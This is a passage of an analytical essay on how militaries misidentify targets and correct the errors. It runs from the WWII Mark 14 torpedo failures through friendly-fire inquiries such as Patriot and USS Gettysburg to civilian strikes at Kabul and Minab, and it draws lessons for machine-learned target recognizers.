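| Contact trigger | Probably December 1941 | Late summer 1943 | About 20 months | September 1943 | About 21 months |

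The March 1945 date comes from the preliminary manual for the Mark 10 exploder, which The Submarine Review credits with solving the latitude problem. By autumn 1943 the Bureau had offered modified Mark 6 exploders and a formula that took magnetic latitude into account. Submariners distrusted both, so the repairs were never properly tested in combat. According to *Torpedoes*, two new magnetic exploders were only ready for fleet trials when the war ended. The Submarine Review cites manuals to argue that improved models did see service, but it offers no patrol reports of their use.

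Individual captains restricted the magnetic trigger much sooner than their commands did. Jacobs did so during his first patrol. According to NavWeaps, many captains left port with the trigger on, as ordered, and switched it off once out of sight of land. The official restriction came first where it was less needed. It applied first to Nimitz's submarines, which hunted mostly in northern waters, where Earth's magnetic field was closer to that at Newport. Christie's submarines worked near the magnetic equator and kept the trigger longest.

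### How the depth fault hid the others

In an invented example from the spring of 1942, a captain sets a torpedo to run at 10 feet and strike the side of a merchant ship whose keel is 15 feet below the surface. The torpedo runs at 20 feet and passes under the keel, so the contact trigger does not fire. The magnetic trigger may still set off the torpedo and sink the ship. If it does, the captain reports a direct hit, and his report is false evidence that the depth control and the contact trigger both work.

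If he instead follows the Bureau's advice to run 10 feet below the keel, he sets 25 feet and the torpedo runs at 35. It passes 20 feet under the keel, where the magnetic trigger may not respond and an explosion would do little damage. He sees a miss and may blame the exploder, his aim or the depth.

After August 1942, a submarine captain allowed for the depth error, and the torpedo ran toward the ship's side at 10 feet. It entered the ship's magnetic field before it reached the hull, and the warhead could explode as much as 50 feet short. Through a periscope, that explosion could look like a hit. Lockwood had believed that the extra depth kept the magnetic trigger from working, so correcting the depth seemed likely to fix both problems.

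Disabling the magnetic trigger exposed a fault in the contact trigger. On 24 July 1943 the submarine *Tinosa* crippled a large Japanese tanker and then hit it repeatedly without an explosion. Her captain saved his last torpedo for inspection. On 31 August Lockwood's men fired three torpedoes at an underwater cliff in Hawaii, and a diver helped recover the one that did not explode. The impact had bent the pins that guided the firing mechanism. The design had worked at 33.5 knots, but the Mark 14 ran at 46.3 knots, which nearly doubled the force of a square hit. Glancing hits were gentler and set off the warhead more often, so Lockwood's captains aimed for them until workshops could fit a lighter mechanism. Repaired torpedoes went to sea in September, within about ten weeks of *Tinosa*'s attack.

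A hypothetical example shows why the contact trigger's fault took so long to emerge. Suppose that 80 of every 100 well-aimed torpedoes run under the ship, and half of those that hit the hull are duds. Crews would see only 10 duds among 90 failures. If engineers then corrected the depth, all 100 torpedoes would hit the hull and 50 would be duds. The correction would appear to have broken the trigger, although the dud rate among hits had not changed.

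Engineers could have avoided this confusion by testing each part separately, using a net to check depth, a steel plate for the contact trigger, and real hulls at several latitudes for the magnetic trigger. Lockwood's staff tested the contact trigger by dropping dummy warheads onto steel from 90 feet, which needed little more than a crane. The Bureau ran tests against armour plate in Chesapeake Bay and reached the same diagnosis.

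### Newport judged its own torpedo

From 1923 Newport had a monopoly on developing and producing American torpedoes. It also tested them, and no outside body checked its results. The lack of outside checks mattered most for depth. A torpedo's depth control measured depth by water pressure, but water flowing past a moving torpedo lowers the pressure at some points on its hull. The control therefore read too shallow and steered the torpedo too deep. Newport checked the depth with a recorder that also measured pressure, at a point on the torpedo with nearly the same error, so the two readings agreed. The recorder was accurate in a tank of still water, where no flow lowered the pressure. Newport occasionally fired torpedoes through nets, but when the results disagreed with the recorder, its staff discounted the nets because they sagged and drifted in currents.

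The Bureau also dismissed warnings from the fleet. In 1938 destroyers practising off California recovered torpedoes with mud on their heads after firing them in water 90 feet deep. The Bureau's investigator gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance. The Bureau also tended to blame crews during the war, as some modern friendly-fire inquiries do.

The Bureau had some grounds for doubting the crews. Using the same equipment, some captains reported hits with more than 60% of their torpedoes and others with fewer than 10%. About 40% of attacks took place at periscope depth between 7 p.m. and 6 a.m., when it was hard to judge a target's speed or see the result. *Culpable Negligence*, a submariner's account in American Heritage, describes a crew that believed it had sunk a tanker. The explosion was probably its own torpedo, which had circled back.

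But the same uncertainty made the reassuring statistics unreliable. A mid-1943 report listed only nine contact-trigger failures among more than 1,800 torpedoes and over 600 hits. A captain who heard no explosion could easily log a dud as a miss, and some captains believed that the Bureau defined a dud as "a skipper's alibi to explain his miss". Captains who secretly disabled the magnetic trigger distorted the figures further, because the Bureau did not know that the trigger could no longer set off their torpedoes early. Cox adds that some exaggerated the size of their targets to justify using more torpedoes per ship.

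Career interests may also have played a part. Christie had led the exploder's development at Newport, and Matthews, drawing on a television documentary, reports that Christie forbade his crews to tamper with it. *Torpedoes* offers a different explanation, that Christie knew the device was unsatisfactory but feared that disabling it everywhere would end its development for the rest of the war. His diary entry on giving in includes the words "We are licked." His fear was reasonable, since the modified exploders never got a fair trial.

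*Damn the torpedoes* (2017), a Montana State University dissertation based on patrol reports and official letters, argues that nearly two years of denial were inevitable and fit sociological theories of how experts defend what they know. The German navy's experience gives this some support. Its torpedoes had nearly the same faults in depth control and in both triggers, its shore establishment responded in similar ways, and four senior officers were eventually court-martialed. But the Royal Navy quickly abandoned magnetic exploders, and the Bureau had brought in outside companies to develop gunnery computers, an equally secret project. Denial was likely where one station controlled design, testing and the interpretation of complaints, but the work could have been organized differently. In 1943 the Bureau's chief, Admiral William Blandy, ruled that no torpedo device should become standard before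 testing "under conditions simulating as nearly as possible those which will be encountered in battle".

### What carries over to learned recognizers

Like the Mark 6 near the equator, Shaya's radar network relied on a regularity in its surroundings that disappeared when the location changed, and it lost most of its accuracy in unfamiliar landscapes. One fault can also hide another in a modern recognizer, as in the torpedo, because the recognizer is one link in a chain. If dust on a lens hides most trucks from the detector, few of them are falsely labelled as launchers. Cleaning the lens would make those false labels appear, and a crew might blame the cleaning. The modern counterpart of the depth recorder is a test set that people labelled from the same blurred images the recognizer receives. If the people and the recognizer make the same mistakes, the recognizer scores well.

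The Mark 6's magnetic trigger responded to one physical quantity, so anyone who knew the local angle of the magnetic field could predict where it would work poorly. A neural network responds to thousands of image features, so testers have to find its limits one condition at a time. The Navy could also switch off the magnetic trigger and rely on the contact trigger, once it had repaired it. When a recognizer is the only means of identification, switching it off leaves no equivalent fallback, and human observers have to do the work.

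A learned recognizer's errors are easier to diagnose than the exploder's were, because engineers can replay a saved recording through the recognizer. A torpedo that exploded destroyed the evidence, and Lockwood's staff had to send a diver to recover a live warhead before they could examine a dud.

Torpedo crews had a strong reason to complain about the exploder, because a failed shot left the target afloat and could reveal the submarine's position to the target's escorts. Captains kept complaining for 18 months, at some risk to their careers. When a target recognizer mislabels a vehicle and the strike succeeds, the crew gets no such sign of a fault, because the weapon works and destroys the vehicle.

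## Friendly-fire inquiries, 1991 to 2026

When forces strike their own side, the target's crew can report it by radio, its unit notices the loss, and a commander has to explain it. A strike on a mislabelled truck does not leave the same evidence, so armed forces investigate friendly fire more thoroughly than other misidentifications. A commander may order an inquiry to learn why the error happened or to decide who is responsible, and witnesses speak differently depending on which purpose they think it serves.

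### Safety and legal investigations

American forces try to keep prevention separate from discipline by running two kinds of investigation. A safety investigation exists only to prevent a repeat. Its investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, and commanders may not use what those witnesses say to punish anyone. A legal investigation, which the Navy usually calls a command investigation, collects facts for discipline, compensation claims and the public record. The rules are in DoDI 6055.07, a Pentagon instruction on reporting and investigating mishaps. Under the instruction, the combatant commander, who directs all American forces in a region, must order a legal investigation when those forces mistakenly kill or injure their own troops or allies in combat. A safety investigation can run at the same time.

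If a sailor watches an IFF display lose friendly aircraft for a week and tells nobody, an engineer needs the sailor's account to learn when the fault began and what its symptoms were. The sailor can give that account to a safety investigator without risk, but in a legal investigation it could amount to admitting neglect of duty, and a lawyer would advise saying as little as possible.

The services share safety reports only with people who need them to prevent accidents, so these franker accounts may never reach a foreign navy that uses the same equipment. The legal report can reach the public, but its witnesses had reasons to be careful about what they said, and officials remove classified material.

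Legal investigations have also failed to establish facts. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1995) examined a Gulf War incident in which American troops killed one American soldier and wounded another. An Army investigation had cleared the officers involved without trying to resolve conflicting claims about warning shots and return fire. Those claims matter for identification as well as guilt, because gunners treat return fire as a sign that a vehicle is hostile. GAO traced the incident to command failures. An armoured cavalry regiment had crossed into another American division's sector at night, with confusing orders and without establishing where its own troops were.

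In 2007 the Department of Defense's inspector general reviewed three successive Army investigations of the death of Corporal Pat Tillman, whom fellow soldiers shot in Afghanistan in 2004. A captain led the first, a lieutenant colonel the second and a brigadier general the third. The inspector general concluded that Tillman's chain of command had made critical errors in reporting the death and in deciding who should investigate it. Repeated investigations also make it harder to establish what happened, because memories fade and evidence may be lost.

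On 14 April 1994 two American F-15 pilots shot down two U.S. Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people aboard. The pilots had flown past the helicopters and mistaken them for Hinds, a Soviet-built type that Iraq used. The helicopters were sending an IFF code meant for use outside the no-fly zone, because their crews did not know to change it at the boundary. GAO reviewed the Air Force's inquiry in 1997 and found that it described the failures of command and control but did not discuss the pilots' duty to report unknown aircraft to the command officer aboard the radar plane. GAO could not determine whether superiors had improperly influenced the decisions on discipline, because the Pentagon refused interviews with officers who had made them.

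### Patriot in 1991 and 2003

Inquiries into the Patriot air-defence system have examined faults in its own rules. On 11 February 1991, the Patriot project office received Israeli data showing that the system's tracking window drifted after eight hours of continuous use. On 21 February the office warned units against "very long run times" but gave no number of hours. On 25 February an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans, after a battery that had been running for more than 100 hours failed to engage it. The corrected software arrived on 26 February, 15 days after the Israeli data. Until then, a limit of eight hours followed by a restart would have been enough.

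The fault at Dhahran made a Patriot battery miss an enemy missile, whereas in 2003 batteries mistook friendly aircraft for enemy missiles. On 23 March, days into the invasion of Iraq, a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent an IFF challenge and got no reply, and its operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

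The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in summary in May 2004, treated the classification rule as a major cause. Engineers had based the criteria on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, which made them broad enough to fit a descending fast jet. The board thought criteria based on the missiles Iraq was likely to have would have been much narrower. It also criticized rules of engagement that let a crew fire in self-defence based on that classification. The battery was working without its full communications equipment, so it could not easily compare its air picture with other units'. The board thought the Tornado's IFF had probably also failed without its crew noticing.

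Patriot units changed their practice within days. According to later accounts, they left the system in automatic mode against ballistic missiles but kept the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone ordered the launchers to ready. On 2 April a unit's software showed an incoming ballistic missile, and an officer gave that order. The system then fired on a U.S. Navy F/A-18 without a further decision, killing the pilot.

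A restriction was in place within ten days of the first loss, but it did not prevent the second. Keeping launchers on standby delayed a shot without making the software's classifications more reliable. The order to make them ready removed the only barrier to firing, and the officer who gave it may have thought he could still decide whether to fire. The software had also misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, so narrower criteria for one class would not have protected the aircraft placed in the other.

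A task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, published a summary of its review in January 2005. It found that the encrypted IFF of the time had performed very poorly, that training exercises had already shown this, and that nobody had had the resolve to fix it. It also noted that Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot units. The batteries therefore observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so a misidentification was likely even if the error rate was very low.

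The British board could identify the rule at fault and say how to narrow it. If the system had used a learned recognizer, there would have been no written criteria to narrow, so the board would have had to recommend new training examples or a ban on using the label for descending aircraft near friendly bases.

### USS *Gettysburg*, December 2024

In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* was coordinating air defence in the Red Sea for the aircraft carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* and its escorts, while Houthi forces in Yemen attacked ships there with drones and missiles. At 11:25 p.m. GMT on 21 December, early on the 22nd local time, the cruiser's crew mistook American F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier for anti-ship cruise missiles and began firing at them. The two men in the first jet ejected just before an SM-2 missile hit it. A second SM-2 passed one or two plane lengths behind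 another jet. Air Force Times, drawing on the Navy's investigation, reported that the ship also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

#### How a friendly jet became "unknown"

When a cruiser's radar detects an object, the combat system gives it a track, which is a symbol with a position, course and speed. Two automatic sources can mark the track as friendly. The ship sends an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, and the software attaches the aircraft's coded reply to the right track. The aircraft also reports its own identity and position over Link 16, an encrypted radio network, and the software has to match that report to the track. If a reply does not arrive, or the software fails to match it, the track can stay "unknown", the label this rule-based recognizer uses when it has no evidence that the aircraft is friendly.

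Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a commentary on the shootdown, explains that the ship automatically sends an encrypted IFF challenge before any missile shot, and that the weapon system will not fire if a valid reply registers. This is a strong safeguard, but it doesn't work when the IFF fails.

The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the fullest account of what was wrong. The two sources that could have marked the jets as friendly, the ship's IFF and Link 16, had both been unreliable for weeks. Sailors told investigators that the IFF often failed intermittently. It showed stale returns, did not display returns from Mode 5 (the current encrypted form of IFF), and did not match returns to tracks in the network through which ships share radar data. Link 16 had been "noticeably degraded", and Air Force Times reports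 that on the night itself it was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m., more than two hours before the shots.

The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift took over the combat information center, the room from which the crew directs the ship's weapons, while the jets were returning. The new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction, although many others aboard did.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why that mattered. Suppose 20 friendly aircraft and 2 enemy missiles approach a ship in one night. If IFF marks 98% of the aircraft correctly, an average of 0.4 friendly aircraft and 2 missiles will appear as unknown, so about 83% of the unknowns are missiles. If IFF fails for half the aircraft, the unknowns will be 10 friendly aircraft and 2 missiles, and only about 17% are missiles. An unknown looks the same on the screen in either case, so a crew that is unaware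 of the fault will treat a probable friend as a probable missile.

Other conditions made the error more likely. The cruiser's crew had to reduce its radar coverage until shortly before the shots because a helicopter was landing on the ship, and the radar plane overhead was having radar trouble. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), the ship had taken no part in planning that night's strikes on Yemen, and its watch team did not understand when aircraft would leave and return. Air Force Times reported that observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

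The cruiser had also operated with its strike group on only 7 of the previous 45 days. Before the deployment, a shortage of refuelling ships had cut their planned ten-day exercise to two days. One official in the group told investigators that they never got the chance to find out what did not work and try another way. A longer exercise might have exposed the matching faults, since they involve data passing between the cruiser and other units.

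#### What people had reported before the shootdown

Parts of the problem were on record earlier. The Navy had spent years modernizing the ship, and GAO's *Navy Ship Modernization* (2024) notes that inspectors in January 2024 found several elements of its weapons systems inoperable or degraded. The Navy then addressed several of the issues, but GAO does not say whether IFF was among them. In June the ship intercepted a target with a missile using its updated software. Such an intercept shows that a ship can hit its target, but it is weak evidence that the ship can tell a friend from an enemy, because everyone involved knows in advance which object is the target.

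A closer warning came early in the deployment, when the Navy identified "significant degradation" in the cruiser's core interoperability system, according to Business Insider. This system is the equipment and software that exchange tracks and identities with other units. The degradation affected identification, among other functions.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | Inspectors find weapons-system elements inoperable or degraded |
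| June 2024 | The ship makes a successful test intercept with updated software |
| September 2024 | The strike group deploys |
| Early in the deployment | The Navy identifies "significant degradation" in the interoperability system |
| Weeks before the shootdown | IFF and Link 16 fail repeatedly |
| 17 December 2024 | GAO publishes its audit of the cruiser modernization |
| 18 December 2024 | The ship arrives in the Red Sea |
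| 21 December 2024, 11:25 p.m. GMT | The ship begins firing on friendly jets |
| January 2025 | The captain leaves his post |
| 4 December 2025 | The Navy releases the investigation |

Someone in the Navy therefore knew about the degradation weeks or months before the shootdown, but public accounts mention no restriction in response. A short order could have told the crew that, while IFF was unreliable, an "unknown" label near the carrier's landing path did not justify a shot without a second source, such as a call to the carrier. Air Force Times reports that the strike group left the IFF failures essentially unaddressed, and The War Zone reports that nobody properly reported them up the chain of command. It is not public whether the ship ever filed a deficiency report with the engineers. The Pentagon's test office could not have caught the problem either, because the Navy ran no operational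 test of the shared-tracking network on this class of combat system in fiscal 2024, according to DOT&E's *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)*.

#### Dividing the causes

The investigators blamed the captain most. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and judged it wrong given all the information available to him. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that they also faulted sailors across the strike group, who had enough information and time to prevent the shots, for not speaking up forcefully. They faulted the admiral in command for not stopping the cruiser from firing at the second jet. According to Air Force Times, almost five minutes passed after the first report before the battle watch captain did anything to stop an engagement, although someone had already said "Stop shooting at us" over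 a voice circuit.

Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s* reports the further criticism that the crew relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This is only partly fair, because nobody had warned the team on duty that the display they trusted was faulty, though shipmates knew. But several signs apart from IFF also suggested that the tracks were friendly aircraft, and a cautious team might have weighed them.

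U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to a lack of shared training, forceful backup and cohesion, and mentions neither IFF nor Link 16. The Aviationist wrote that no mechanical failure contributed, although its own account includes the malfunctioning IFF. The Navy may have counted the software faults as a condition that the captain should have managed. The investigators listed the "deficient condition" of IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances, and held that he could have understood and mitigated it. That reasoning is suitable for judging a captain, but an engineer or a foreign navy reading only the summary would conclude that the remedy was training.

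Removing any one of several conditions would probably have saved the aircraft, so it is more useful to ask which of them could cause the same error on another ship under another captain than to assign percentages of blame. The IFF fault could cause it again. The War Zone quotes a Navy officer telling reporters that the problem "was not just a cruiser issue" and existed "across the board". The weak link between this ship and its group was more specific to one deployment.

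The investigators still had reason to emphasize preparation and judgement. More than 30 American warships took part in the fighting, and public accounts describe no other ship that shot down an American fighter. If many of them had the same IFF fault, their crews coped with it. The fault exposed many ships to this error, which poor preparation made much more likely on the ship that shot down the fighter.

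#### Corrections and what the public learned

The Navy says it has spent over $55 million since the shootdown on correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the combat system these ships use, a sum that covers more than IFF. It also began 15 training initiatives and set up an Office of Warfighting Advantage to bring lessons from mishaps into training. In December 2025, 347 days after the shootdown, an officer described the software work as still in progress. The Navy has given no date on which corrected IFF software reached the ships, so the time to revision is unknown. The starting date is also unclear. American ships had been fighting in the Red Sea for about 14 months when the *Gettysburg* fired, and either no crew had recognized the IFF fault as a general one, or crews had reported it and were waiting for a repair.

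The shootdown, which destroyed a jet priced at roughly $60 million, nevertheless seems to have brought the fault attention that weeks of intermittent failures on the cruiser had not. Engineers then looked for the fault on other ships and found it.

The public learned little about the shootdown for a year. American Homefront Project's *Details remain murky on why a Navy cruiser launched a missile* (2025) reported in January that the Navy was still investigating. That month, according to Breaking Defense (2025), Admiral Jim Kilby, the Navy's second most senior officer, promised to learn and apply "real time" lessons from the shootdown. One of the airmen had written an account for squadron mates, which a third party posted on social media. Investigators attributed the disclosures to the crew's anger that nobody was acting to prevent a repeat or holding anyone accountable.

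The report on the *Gettysburg* was the most heavily redacted of the four the Navy released on the deployment. Officials withheld names and punishments and blacked out many of the conclusions. Navy engineers can still learn from the full text, and the lead investigator, Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, recommended sending the report to dozens of units and commands. But outsiders cannot check whether the recommendations on equipment were as specific as those on people.

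Redactions also make it unclear whether the captain's departure was a punishment. The War Zone and Air Force Times report that the Navy relieved him in January 2025, but the Navy also uses "relieve" for routine changes of command, and The Washington Times notes that he had completed a standard two-year tour. If other captains believe that he lost his command for failing to manage a known fault, some will report faults sooner, and others will be careful about what they put in writing. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, set a different example when he signed off on the investigation, writing that he had himself failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the strike group.

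### When an ally makes the error

In March 2026, early in the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, counts the losses among the friendly-fire incidents of the war's first weeks. Neither government appears to have published an inquiry report by early December 2026. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the Kuwaitis relied on a recognizer's label, a missing IFF reply, or their own eyes and an expectation of Iranian aircraft, each of which would call for a different correction.

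Friendly fire between allies is harder to investigate because the evidence is split. The force that fired has the radar recordings, the operators and their orders. The force that lost the aircraft has the flight plan and the maintenance record of the IFF equipment. An engineer needs both sets of evidence to learn whether the aircraft failed to reply or the ground station failed to register its reply. Each government also has reasons to withhold evidence. Recordings can reveal how well a radar performs, IFF codes are highly secret, and admitting fault may have legal and diplomatic consequences.

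The country that investigates an error also may not control the system that made it. After the Tornado loss, the British board could recommend tighter criteria for the Patriot, but only the Americans could change them. Kuwait uses American-made aircraft and air-defence missiles, so an error by its forces could expose a fault that American engineers are responsible for and that other customers share. With Aegis the problem is reversed, because Japan, Spain and several other countries have Aegis ships. If the IFF fault extended to their software versions, they needed to hear about it from the U.S. Navy, since they could not have learned this from the public summary.

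An ally's error can also go almost unnoticed when the attack fails. In February 2024 a German warship in the Red Sea mistakenly targeted an American MQ-9 Reaper drone. Business Insider reports that the ship's missiles never reached the drone because of a technical malfunction on board. The Americans therefore suffered no loss that would have required them to hold an inquiry.

An analyst who searches a lessons-learned system for "friendly fire" could miss a case that was officially described in other words. On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz, and two days later U.S. Central Command attributed the pilot's ejection to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Phillips (2026) reported in *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* that the Pentagon would not call it friendly fire. Slayton uses the term, but notes that it was unclear whether anything had hit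 the F-16 before it went down. The phrase "incorrect targeting" could mean that someone misclassified the F-16, or that a missile meant for a drone followed the wrong object. Central Command says a full investigation is under way.

### Errors that no inquiry covers

Friendly-fire inquiries give a biased sample of misidentifications because they begin with a loss and do not count the times when the same equipment gave the same wrong label and nobody fired. The *Gettysburg* case includes one jet destroyed, one narrowly missed and one targeted but spared. Central Command's first announcement mentioned only the destroyed jet. The other two became public because investigators were already examining the same few minutes. If the crew had held fire on all three, the wrong labels would probably have been recorded only in a maintenance log, if at all.

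Even a thorough inquiry cannot establish an error rate. Investigators can explain how an IFF reply failed to attach to a track, but to learn how often that happens, someone would have to review recordings of ordinary nights and count the friendly aircraft that appeared as unknown. Without that count, a commander cannot tell whether the fault affects one aircraft in ten or one in ten thousand, and a validity limit requires that figure.

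Friendly-fire inquiries also leave out enemy aircraft that a recognizer labels as friendly. And when a crew mistakes a civilian truck for a launcher and destroys it, the victims are outside the chain of command that ordered the strike, so their families cannot require its commander to account for the missing vehicle, as a squadron can for a missing jet.

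## Strikes on civilians and the errors that go unrecorded

When a force strikes a civilian target it wrongly identified, news of the error usually has to come from that force's own battle damage assessment. In an air campaign, analysts often make that assessment from the same kind of overhead video the crew used to choose the target. They mainly ask whether the weapon hit its aim point and what damage it did.

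### What the assessment checks

The US military assesses battle damage in three stages. Analysts first judge the physical damage, then whether the target can still do its job, and finally how the strike affected the larger system the target belonged to, such as an air-defence network. In the first two stages, they take the target's identity as given. If the brigade in the desert example destroys a water tanker labelled as a launcher, an analyst can truthfully record that the target is destroyed and cannot launch missiles.

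Signs of damage can seem to confirm a wrong label. On 29 August 2021 an American drone struck a car in Kabul that analysts had followed for hours, believing that it carried explosives. Central Command, which directed American operations in the region, announced that large secondary explosions showed that the car had held a substantial amount of explosive material. Journalists found that the driver was an aid worker who had been loading water containers. The strike had killed him and nine relatives, seven of them children. On 17 September the Pentagon admitted the error and said that a propane tank had probably caused the second blast. People had made the identification, but if a learned recognizer had labelled the containers as bombs, the blast would have seemed to confirm that label too.

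The Pentagon corrected its account because reporters could reach the house and the neighbours. In 2015, an American gunship crew mistook a hospital in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, for a Taliban target and killed 42 people. The hospital belonged to Doctors Without Borders, an international medical charity, which knew what the gunship had fired on and published its own report. A farming family in a district that journalists cannot enter has no such help in documenting a mistaken strike.

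### Comparing the air and the ground

Larry Lewis, who led several studies of civilian casualties for the American military, examined incidents in Afghanistan in which ground investigators had established that a strike harmed civilians. The first assessment from the air had missed the civilian casualties in 19 of 21 cases. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 99%, but even at 70%, aerial video would have missed the casualties in most of the incidents. The sample includes only incidents that someone had a reason to investigate on the ground, so it does not give a rate for all strikes.

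An analyst can miss a civilian casualty without missing a misidentification, because civilians also die beside targets that a crew identified correctly. But an analyst who cannot tell that the dead were civilians usually cannot tell that the target was civilian either. Lewis found that misidentification was a leading cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan.

In *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (The New York Times, 2021), Azmat Khan examined what happened when a report of harm did reach the military. Through freedom-of-information requests and lawsuits, she obtained more than 1,300 confidential Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties in the air war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. They covered September 2014 to January 2018. The Pentagon had judged 216 of the reports credible, about one in six. Khan and her colleagues also visited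 more than 100 strike sites and interviewed survivors.

According to the military, misidentification played a part in only about 4% of the casualty cases. At the sites the reporters visited, it was a major factor in 17% of incidents. Those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries, or more than twice as many casualties per incident as in the other strikes. The reporters did not choose their sites at random, and they may have defined misidentification more broadly than the Pentagon did. Still, the direction of the gap is consistent with Lewis's comparison, since the military assessors rarely visited a site or spoke to a witness.

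One file describes a strike in Ramadi, Iraq, in November 2015. The crew had watched a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into a building they took for an Islamic State fighting position. A later review found that the object was a child, who died in the strike. The file was unusually informative about what aerial video can and cannot distinguish. Yet across the files, Khan found few documented attempts to identify root causes or lessons, and no finding of wrongdoing or disciplinary action.

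The misidentification of a civilian target can therefore affect a published limit only after several steps. Someone must allege harm, the military must match the allegation to one of its own strikes, an assessor must accept it, and the file must give misidentification as the cause. Then someone must write down a lesson and send it to the office that owns the recognizer, the database or the order. In a hypothetical case where 100 strikes hit misidentified civilian targets, 40 lead to an allegation, the military accepts a sixth of those, and a quarter of the accepted files name the right cause, fewer than two of the 100 errors reach the last step. Correcting an error rate when so few errors are followed up is a separate statistical problem.

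### The 2022 plan and the loss of its staff

After the Kabul strike and Khan's reporting, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan in August 2022. Its 11 objectives included reducing the risk of target misidentification and standardizing how the military reports, stores and learns from data on civilian harm. A Defense Department instruction made the plan standing policy in December 2023. Both were attempts to create a process for feeding errors back into practice, which the assessment files lacked.

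The investigative newsroom ProPublica reported in March 2026 that about 200 people had worked on the plan, roughly 30 of them at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence near the Pentagon. Under the plan, specialists would map where civilians lived and worked before an operation and check the no-strike list, which names protected sites such as schools and hospitals. After a report of harm, staff would assess or investigate it and feed the lessons into training.

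The Joint Special Operations Command gave the clearest sign that the path could work. Wes Bryant, a former Air Force targeting specialist who advised the programme, wrote in notes for a Senate briefing that the commander, Admiral Frank Bradley, ordered "comprehensive lookbacks" at strikes that had gone wrong. Bradley then used the findings to mandate changes. Bryant is a committed supporter of the programme, and outsiders cannot check which changes he meant. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, found that some of the new policies were difficult for outsiders to monitor.

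GAO reviewed the plan in March 2024 and credited the Pentagon with progress, but found that officials in some commands were unsure what counted as an improvement and how to apply the plan in a large-scale war. The plan had grown out of counterterrorism campaigns, in which a drone crew might watch one house for days. Some critics inside the military objected to the whole idea, arguing that the law of war and existing targeting rules already protected civilians and that more oversight could make commanders hesitate.

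The Pentagon dismantled most of the programme in 2025, before it had answered in practice GAO's question about large wars. ProPublica's sources estimated that about 90% of the mission was gone. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, though the command refilled a few posts for the war with Iran. The Pentagon cannot formally close the Center without Congress's approval, but Bryant said the Center had "no mission or mandate or budget". The offices that the instruction had assigned duties to no longer had the people to carry them out.

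### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Associated Press reported that Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm, had identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children. Iranian officials have given higher totals.

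The building had once belonged to the neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) showed that Iran fenced it off between 2013 and 2016. Workers opened three public entrances, took down the watchtowers, painted a sports field on the asphalt and coloured the walls blue and pink. But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps the armed forces develop targets, gave Central Command a record that still labelled the building a military target, and Central Command's officers used it to draw up the strike coordinates.

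The Minab strike resulted from an error in stored data. The missiles flew where planners had sent them, and no public evidence suggests that a sensor misread the building. Someone had classified the building correctly years earlier, but nobody updated the label after the building changed.

#### The note that did not reach the database

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarizing a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019 with a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the official database from which the military develops targets. Analysts reviewed the building several more times in later years, but nobody updated the database.

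The central database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and GAO reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. During operations in Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

The same weakness led American aircraft to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, killing three people. The Central Intelligence Agency had wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Its director, George Tenet, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the agency's staff were overstretched. Military planners had assumed that the agency had verified the site. Twenty-seven years later, Central Command's planners appear to have made a similar assumption about a DIA record.

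Engineers received American submariners' complaints about their torpedoes but did not believe them. In the Minab case, the people who could have removed the target never saw the analyst's 2019 note. An accurate, early, written correction can still have no effect if it sits in a system that target planners do not use.

#### Warnings about old data

The targeting system did contain something like a validity limit. A building's label is reliable only while the building stays the same, so the date of the last check limits the label much as a visibility figure limits a camera. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development software alerted users to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency" as they rushed to supply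 targets at the start of the war.

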